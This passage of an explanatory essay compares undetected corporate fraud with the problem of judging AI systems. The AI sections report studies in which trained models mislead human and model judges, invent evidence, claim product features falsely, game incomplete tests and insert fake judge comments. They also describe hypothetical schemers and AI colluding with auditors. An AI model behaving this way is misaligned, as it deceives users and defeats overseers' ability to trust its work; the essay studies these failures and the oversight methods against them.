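| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the top two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find problems in the accounts.

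The last step is to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If those were a third of the total:

3.39% ÷ 0.332 ≈ 10.2%

So about one large listed company in ten was committing securities fraud in a given year, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent.

### How far to trust the estimate

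The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which is surprising given that Andersen audited Enron. The SEC had also punished Andersen over its audits of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management, finding in *Arthur Andersen LLP* that the firm knew or was reckless in not knowing that its reports were false.

If fraud were one and a half times as common among Andersen's clients, the true detection rate would be one half, and the share of companies committing fraud would fall to about 7 percent. But Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's were worse. Other researchers mostly agree. *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality* (2011) reports no overall difference in audit quality between Andersen and its rivals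 from 1992 to 2001, though Andersen's riskiest clients had more aggressive accounts from August 2000. Kumar and Lim (2015), in *Was Andersen's audit quality lower than its peers?*, also found little difference overall, but found that Andersen was less willing in 2000 to warn that a client might fail.

Dyck and colleagues repeated their comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have ended. Andersen's former clients and the other companies then had similar rates of corrected accounts and SEC cases. The ratio for shareholder lawsuits was still 0.63, where 1 would mean equal rates. With so few lawsuits, chance could easily explain the difference, but the result isn't very reassuring.

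The calculation also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. It surely missed some, especially since about a quarter of these clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. Any fraud it missed would put the true detection rate below one third and the true fraud rate above 10 percent, which is why the economists call their estimate a lower bound.

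Calling the estimate a lower bound is too strong, because other errors could push it the opposite way. Most of the cases behind the one-third figure are corrected accounts, and a company can correct its accounts without having committed fraud, for example when a nervous new auditor insists on changing a judgment that the old one had reasonably accepted. The measure closest to accounting fraud has only seven cases at Andersen's former clients. If two had stayed hidden, its ratio would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29. Leaving out communication and transport companies raises it to 0.59, although the ratio for corrected accounts barely changes.

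The 10 percent figure also combines different kinds of misconduct. The 3.39 percent comes from shareholder lawsuits, and using their own ratio of 0.47 would give 7.2 percent. Dyck and colleagues chose the lower ratio because a new auditor wouldn't discover something like the auction house Sotheby's fixing prices with a competitor, which led to one of these lawsuits. That is a fair point, but their choice assumes that such frauds stay hidden as often as false accounts do. The interval of 7 to 14 percent reflects only chance variation in the number of cases, not these doubts. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put detection at one quarter and fraud at one company in seven.

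Other methods give very different answers. Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, trained statistical models on companies that regulators had punished. From these they estimated that 22.3 percent of listed companies misreport in a punishable way in an average year, and that regulators eventually punish only 3.5 percent of those that start. The models are decent but not excellent, ranking a punished company as riskier than an unpunished one 78 percent of the time. The models were also trained only on frauds that regulators caught, which may not resemble the rest.

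Much of the disagreement is about what to count. By the Andersen method, about 41 percent of large companies have something worse than a clerical error in their accounts in a given year, but most of these errors are probably not fraud. Researchers also start from different lists of known cases. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) uses 1,099 SEC cases collected by hand to examine the biases in four popular databases.

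It seems safe to conclude that a large share of corporate fraud stays hidden, probably more than half. The 10 percent figure is much less certain, and it describes American companies before the 2002 reforms had taken full effect.

### The cases side by side

The costs in this table are rough, and the tests are the simplest ones that would have been hard to fool.

| Case | What overseers examined | Who supplied it | Test that would have settled it, and cost | What exposed it | How long it lasted |
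|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine | Bank statements and confirmations | Wasendorf | Write to the bank at an address the auditor found herself: a stamp | A new electronic confirmation system, then a confession | Nearly 20 years |
| Madoff | Account statements, trading records, testimony | Madoff | Ask DTC what shares he held: a letter | Withdrawals in a financial crisis, then a confession | At least 16 years |
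| Enron | Accounts and board papers | Enron's executives | Trace who would bear the losses of its special purpose entities: weeks of expert work with full access | A newspaper and short sellers, then Enron's own corrections | About 4 years |
| Wirecard | Letters from a trustee, later forged bank documents | Wirecard, the trustee and apparently bank employees | Ask each bank's head office: a few letters | An insider and the *Financial Times*, then the banks | At least 3 years |
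| Luckin | Reported sales | Luckin | Compare random security videos with recorded orders: days of work | An anonymous report that a short seller published | Three quarters of false sales |
| Theranos | Demonstrations, reports, forecasts | Holmes and Balwani | Test numbered blood samples on an isolated Edison: a few dozen volunteers | Employees and a reporter, then federal inspectors | About 5 years |
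| Bre-X | Tests of crushed rock | Bre-X | Drill beside the old holes: about $1 million | A mining company about to take a stake | About 3 years |
| Schön | Graphs in papers | Schön | Watch him make and measure a device: a few days | Physicists who noticed identical noise | About 4 years |

In all eight cases, the overseers relied on evidence from the person or company making the claim. Many of them reconciled it, recalculated it and asked intelligent questions about it, but they rarely got evidence from a source the claimant couldn't influence.

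The decisive test was usually cheap compared with the money at stake. The drilling that exposed Bre-X cost a tiny fraction of what investors had paid for its shares. These tests look easier in hindsight, because a large company makes thousands of claims in its accounts and an auditor can't verify all of them. But most of these frauds depended on one central claim, such as that the money was in the bank or the gold was in the ground, and it was clear even beforehand that this claim mattered most.

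Skeptics had usually appeared well before the frauds collapsed. Investment firms avoided Madoff, Pfizer lost interest in Theranos, and Chanos bet against Enron. The people with good reasons for doubt often lacked the power to demand an answer or had nothing to gain by speaking publicly. The SEC and EY had the power but didn't use it well. Freeport was an exception because it had the expertise, the right to drill and a strong reason to care about the result.

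### False data, misleading form and willful blindness

Peregrine, Madoff, Wirecard, Luckin, Bre-X and Schön all supplied false data about bank balances, trades, sales, gold or measurements. An overseer could reason correctly from such data and still reach the wrong conclusion, as Kilborn did when it calculated the size of Bre-X's deposit. Independent confirmation works well against this kind of fraud because it replaces the false data with better data.

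Asking outside parties to confirm records would have helped much less at Enron. Many of the special purpose entities and contracts were real, and a bank that had lent to one of the entities could truthfully have confirmed the loan. The accounts misled people because the way the deals were structured hid their financial effect. An entity that supposedly protected Enron from losses could not do so if it held only Enron's own shares. To discover this, someone had to trace a whole deal and ask who would pay if it went wrong.

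Theranos used both methods. Its revenue claims were false, but its claims about the military grew out of a real though minor relationship.

Some overseers had reasons not to look closely. The analyst who called Enron a "black box" was content as long as the profits continued, and Walgreens' executives feared losing the Theranos deal to a competitor. The Iraqi general who bought fake bomb detectors went to prison over bribes. Giving such people better evidence achieves little unless someone else who can act on it also sees it.

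Outsiders often struggle to tell whether an overseer is unwilling, overworked or confused. Inexperience and lack of time explain most of the SEC's failure to pursue the replies that contradicted Madoff, though it looks like willful blindness. EY's long reliance on Wirecard's trustee could have come from carelessness, a wish to keep the client or both.

The Andersen experiment suggests that motivation matters a lot in detecting fraud. The misconduct had already begun when Andersen's clients came under suspicion, and much of the evidence was presumably already in their files. Once new auditors, reporters and short sellers had a strong reason to look, problems in the accounts emerged at about three times the rate at other companies.

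### The frauds that failed

Every fraud in the table was eventually exposed, and those that were never exposed may be different. Suppose that in 100 of 200 frauds, an outsider such as a bank holds a record that could disprove the central claim. If 60 of these checkable frauds are exposed but only 10 of the others are, 86 percent of known frauds will be checkable, compared with half of all frauds. A letter to such an outsider would have settled many of the famous cases, but this may be partly because checkable frauds are more likely to be exposed.

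The figures on who reveals fraud also cover only frauds that came to light. Employees revealed 26 of the 216 frauds in the 2009 study, or 12 percent. If those 216 were only a third of the frauds that existed, employees revealed about 4 percent of the total, and auditors about 2.5 percent. The sample also contains only large listed companies, so it would have excluded Madoff's investment business, Theranos and Peregrine.

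Famous frauds aren't typical even of frauds that were exposed. In that study, frauds revealed by someone outside management had typically lasted 1.2 years. Every case in the table except Luckin lasted at least twice that long. People write books about frauds that fooled eminent experts for a long time, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often experts are fooled.

Successful oversight leaves little trace. If an auditor insists on writing to the bank and the finance director quietly resigns, there may be no lawsuit or newspaper story. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see frauds that boards stopped early or that people never attempted because they expected someone to check.

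## What the cases imply for judging AI systems

Some AI developers face a version of the auditor's problem. They want a system that gives correct answers, but many tasks have no answer key, so they rely on a judge's approval. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people grade a model's answers and developers train a second model to predict the grades. The developers then adjust the first model over many rounds until its answers get high predicted grades.

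The comparison with fraud depends on three premises, one of which is that developers train the system to win a judge's approval. They do this for advice, summaries and research, but in mathematics and programming they can often reward the system for matching a known answer or passing a test instead.

The judge of an AI system sees mostly what the system supplies. Someone who grades a summary without reading the original document is in much the same position as Kilborn, which calculated the size of Bre-X's deposit from Bre-X's own numbers.

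The comparison also requires that a convincing wrong answer sometimes be easier to produce than a right one. Wasendorf found it easier to forge a bank statement than to find the money, and a model can produce an invented statistic as easily as a real one. But this isn't true of every task. For example, a sorting program is hard to fake if the judge can run it on her own lists.

### A child hires a chief executive

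Ajeya Cotra gave the best-known version of this argument in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). In it, an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. He can interview the candidates and set them trial tasks, but he can't see résumés or call references. Some candidates are "saints" who want to help him, some are "sycophants" who will do whatever pleases him in the short term, and some are "schemers" who want the company for themselves.

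The child could ask each candidate to explain a strategy, but he can't tell a good strategy from one that sounds good. If he picks the adult whose decisions most resemble his own, the company will be run by an eight-year-old's standards. He could also let each candidate run the company for a while and compare the results, but sycophants and schemers would both make their results look good.

Cotra's child is worse off than the overseers in most of the fraud cases because the rules of the story prevent him from asking anyone else. The SEC, for example, could have written to DTC. Her analogy therefore fits most of today's uses less well than it fits a future in which systems are far more capable than anyone checking them. She also gives an example closer to Madoff, in which developers reward a financial adviser model for making its customers money, and it learns to put their money into Ponzi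 schemes because the returns look so good.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has described a longer failure scenario with some of the same elements. AI advisers invest their clients' money in a Ponzi scheme, and an automated factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond sensibly by penalizing any fraud they later discover, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. These measures work for a long time, but eventually machines build the cameras and conduct the audits, and the only remaining failures are those that never appear in any report. Christiano expects a better outcome than this, mainly because he thinks people will have more time to solve the problem.

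Another writer on AI risk has used Ponzi schemes to illustrate a failure to generalize, in which a pattern holds in all the data collected so far but breaks under new conditions. Madoff's clients could infer little from years of prompt payments about what would happen in a financial crisis, and a model's good test record may be an equally poor guide to conditions the tests left out. Investors who asked how Madoff made his money learned more than those who assumed the payments would continue.

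### People as judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes more convincing to people. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 people the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

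The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer as right, which is what a false positive means here:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted grades for similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

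The models' accuracy barely improved. On the reading task, the trained model backed wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The model trained on the programming task wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings, because three minutes is very little time to check a long passage and both models were small even in 2024. But lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. The flaw was in the reward, since accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead.

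A model could give wrong answers because training has damaged its knowledge or because it no longer reports what it knows. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities with a shopping assistant. A customer asks for a feature, such as 5G on a phone, and only the assistant can see the product details. When those details showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8 percent of cases before training for customer satisfaction and 67.9 percent after. When the information was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. After training, more than 80 percent of the assistant's responses earned the top rating.

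The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. These estimates changed much less than its claims did, as if a company had kept accurate ledgers but started sending investors different numbers. True but misleading statements also became more common, and they harmed customers' decisions nearly twice as much as before. Holmes's half-truths about the military were effective in the same way.

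### Models as judges

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model as the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems, grade its own answers without an answer key, and train on the grades. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was actually correct stayed at about 20 percent.

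Zhou had deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. A simple formula shows why this matters:

share accepted = (share correct × acceptance rate for correct answers) + (share wrong × acceptance rate for wrong answers)

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right. A judge that accepts those 20 answers and nine-tenths of the other 80 will pass 92, overstating the model's accuracy by 72 points. If the model gets 95 right, even a judge that accepts everything will overstate its accuracy by only 5 points. When Zhou let a model write out its reasoning, it got 84 percent of a similar set of problems right, and the gap between its judged and actual accuracy shrank to about 9 points. A judge that accepts most wrong answers therefore overstates accuracy the most on tasks the system usually gets wrong, which tend to be the tasks where people most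 need a judge.

Giving a judge more to read can make its decisions worse. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that a weak judge accepted 57.8 percent of answers to a set of factual questions when only 23.2 percent were correct, and accepted even more when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Careful instructions to the judge may not help much either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that raised the score a judge gave from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying phrases the judge favored. Rewriting a judge's instructions over six rounds failed to make it reliable.

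### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers can examine a model in ways that no regulator could examine Madoff. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing one detail each time, without the model remembering earlier attempts. Liang and colleagues did something similar when they varied what the assistant knew about a product. Madoff, by contrast, remembered every earlier examination when the SEC questioned him under oath. Developers can also copy a model, retrain the copy with a different reward and compare the two versions.

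Unlike the prosecutors of Holmes and Braun, an overseer of an AI system doesn't have to prove intent. She can withdraw a model because its answers mislead people, whatever the cause. But intentional deception can leave useful clues, as when Holmes threatened former employees and Wasendorf insisted on opening the bank's letters himself. A model that has gradually come to make convincing mistakes without intending to deceive may have no cover-up to discover.

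The prospect of prison presumably deters many executives, but a model has no savings or liberty to lose. Developers can penalize deceptive answers in training, but Cotra warns that this might teach a model to hide its deception better. On the other hand, Madoff had to continue his fraud because stopping would have exposed him. A model that has given one misleading answer has no similar need to give another, unless training has taught it a longer-term goal.

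Copies of a model also tend to share its mistakes, so a second opinion from one may add little. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of three models from different developers accepted an answer only if all three agreed, but it still accepted 55 percent of the trained model's wrong answers. All three judged how plausible the same answer looked, much as Bre-X's laboratories all tested the same salted rock.

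Judging AI systems may differ from these cases most in how much the judge can understand. An SEC examiner who received DTC's records could have understood them at once. But if a future system designs an experiment or a factory that no person can follow, the judge may not know which record to ask for.

### Which tests carry over

The tests that exposed frauds, or would have, have rough counterparts for AI:

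| Test for fraud | Nearest counterpart for AI | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside confirmation, such as a letter to the bank | Compare the answer with a source the system can't influence | Good experiments, where such a source exists |
| Re-measurement, such as drilling beside Bre-X's holes | Have the judge work out an answer before using the system's | Good experiments, where the judge can do the task |
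| Rewarded critics, such as short sellers | Train a second model to argue that the answer is wrong | Encouraging but mixed experiments |
| Insiders, such as Theranos's laboratory staff | Examine the model's internal activity, or reward models for reporting each other | Mixed experiments for the former, argument for the latter |
| Results that can't be faked, such as large withdrawals | Wait to see what happens in the real world | Mostly argument |

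Outside confirmation works well when it covers the whole claim. Zhou found that rewarding exact matches with the correct answer left the judge's scores almost unchanged and raised accuracy slightly. But Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used an incomplete set of tests to train models to write programs. The programs' pass rate rose to 86 percent on those tests, but on the complete set it peaked at 49 percent and then fell to 12. A confirmed bank balance can mislead in the same way if the company borrowed the money.

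### A judge that answers first

In Zhou's most striking result, a judge told to recompute the answer while looking at the system's accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first cut this to 1.2 percent, even though the system's answer was still in view. A wrong answer could then pass only if the judge independently made the same mistake.

The method depends on how good the judge is at the task. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) shows that when the judge is wrong, training reproduces its mistake and the scores still look excellent. The gains can also be modest. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that in tests with questions about images, answering first raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13 percent. Telling the judges to be conservative raised it by 25 percent,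 though the effects varied between judges.

Freeport could easily drill its own holes to check for gold, but there may be no judge able to work out the answers to the problems people most want advanced AI to solve.

### Debate as a rewarded critic

A judge that can't solve a problem may still recognize a mistake if somebody points it out. Debate uses this idea by rewarding one model for answering and another for persuading the judge that the answer is wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF means training on the verdicts of an AI judge, and reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the developers wanted.)

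One model answered a competition-style mathematics problem as the solver and wrote a short critique as the critic. A weaker model then judged the answer eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

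| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or 45 percent. Accuracy also held up after its peak with the critic, whereas with the judge alone it fell while the rewards kept rising. This second benefit is more useful because developers without an answer key can't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop.

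When trained with the judge alone, the solver also began inserting comments written as if they came from the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, it did so almost every time. It didn't develop this habit when the game included a critic. Wasendorf had similarly forged a bank employee's signature to confirm his own balance.

The critic had some of the faults of a dishonest short seller, because it gained by persuading the judge and not by being right. Before the researchers limited the length of its critiques, it won almost every debate by writing long ones. Even with the limit, it learned to quibble about the wording of problems. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver. Letting the solver reply helped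 in that case.

As a remedy, the researchers tried using the correct answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the truth, but the critic learned slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent. They also describe a similar experiment by another group in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. By their summary, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate without any training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

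These results are encouraging for mathematics, where a critic can point to a specific faulty step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to spot in subjective questions. Their judge also closely resembled the model it judged, unlike a human judging a much more capable system.

### Looking inside a model

Employees exposed many frauds because they saw what outsiders couldn't. For AI, the closest equivalent to an insider's view may be the model's own internal activity, which developers can record. One detector based on such recordings had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. When Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models, which had become misleading through ordinary training, it did little better than chance.

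Beigi and colleagues had more success. During training, their models learned to predict what the incomplete tests would accept, and this ability appeared before cheating was common. The researchers traced this ability in the models' internal activity, and suppressing the relevant patterns reduced the cheating. But they were looking for a kind of cheating they already understood, which is easier than searching for an unknown one.

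A good result from such a tool would still need interpretation. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the problem to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping program. If developers change how they train a model and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at recognizing when they would catch it.

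Cotra writes that optimists hope developers could reward models for reporting each other's misconduct, much as American law rewards people who report fraud against the government. Pessimists reply that sufficiently capable models with their own goals might gain more by cooperating with each other. The disagreement is about future systems, and neither side has direct evidence.

### Research that can't wait for the result

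Volkswagen programmed its cars to control their emissions only during laboratory tests, and some emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Measuring emissions during real driving exposed the cheating. Developers can often check an AI system's work in real use too, since they can see whether a program it wrote runs or crashes for its users. But they can't safely give a system the opportunity to seize power to find out whether it would.

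In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this concern to a plan, favored by some developers, to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They assume that the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging anything, but argue that the research could still be convincing and badly wrong. Training removes the errors that human reviewers notice, so those that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for.

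Combining many studies may not help if they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10 percent. Analysts, investors and regulators have a similar problem when they all start from a company's audited accounts.

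In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose an error, as they did for the 19th-century belief that light travels through an ether. But a mistaken AI safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

This is an argument, not an experimental result. The study by Wen and colleagues supports one step of it, finding that training concentrated errors where people miss them, but it covered only short tasks and small models. Human researchers also make systematic mistakes, and nobody has measured whether AI agents' mistakes on safety research are harder to catch than theirs.

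Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways to find out. Researchers could give agents a research problem that people solved after the agents' training data ends, then compare the agents' conclusions with the known answer. They could also have one team hide errors in a set of papers and see how many another team finds. Thailand tested its bomb detectors in much the same way. But the testers knew where the explosives were, and nobody yet knows the answers to the most important questions about advanced AI.
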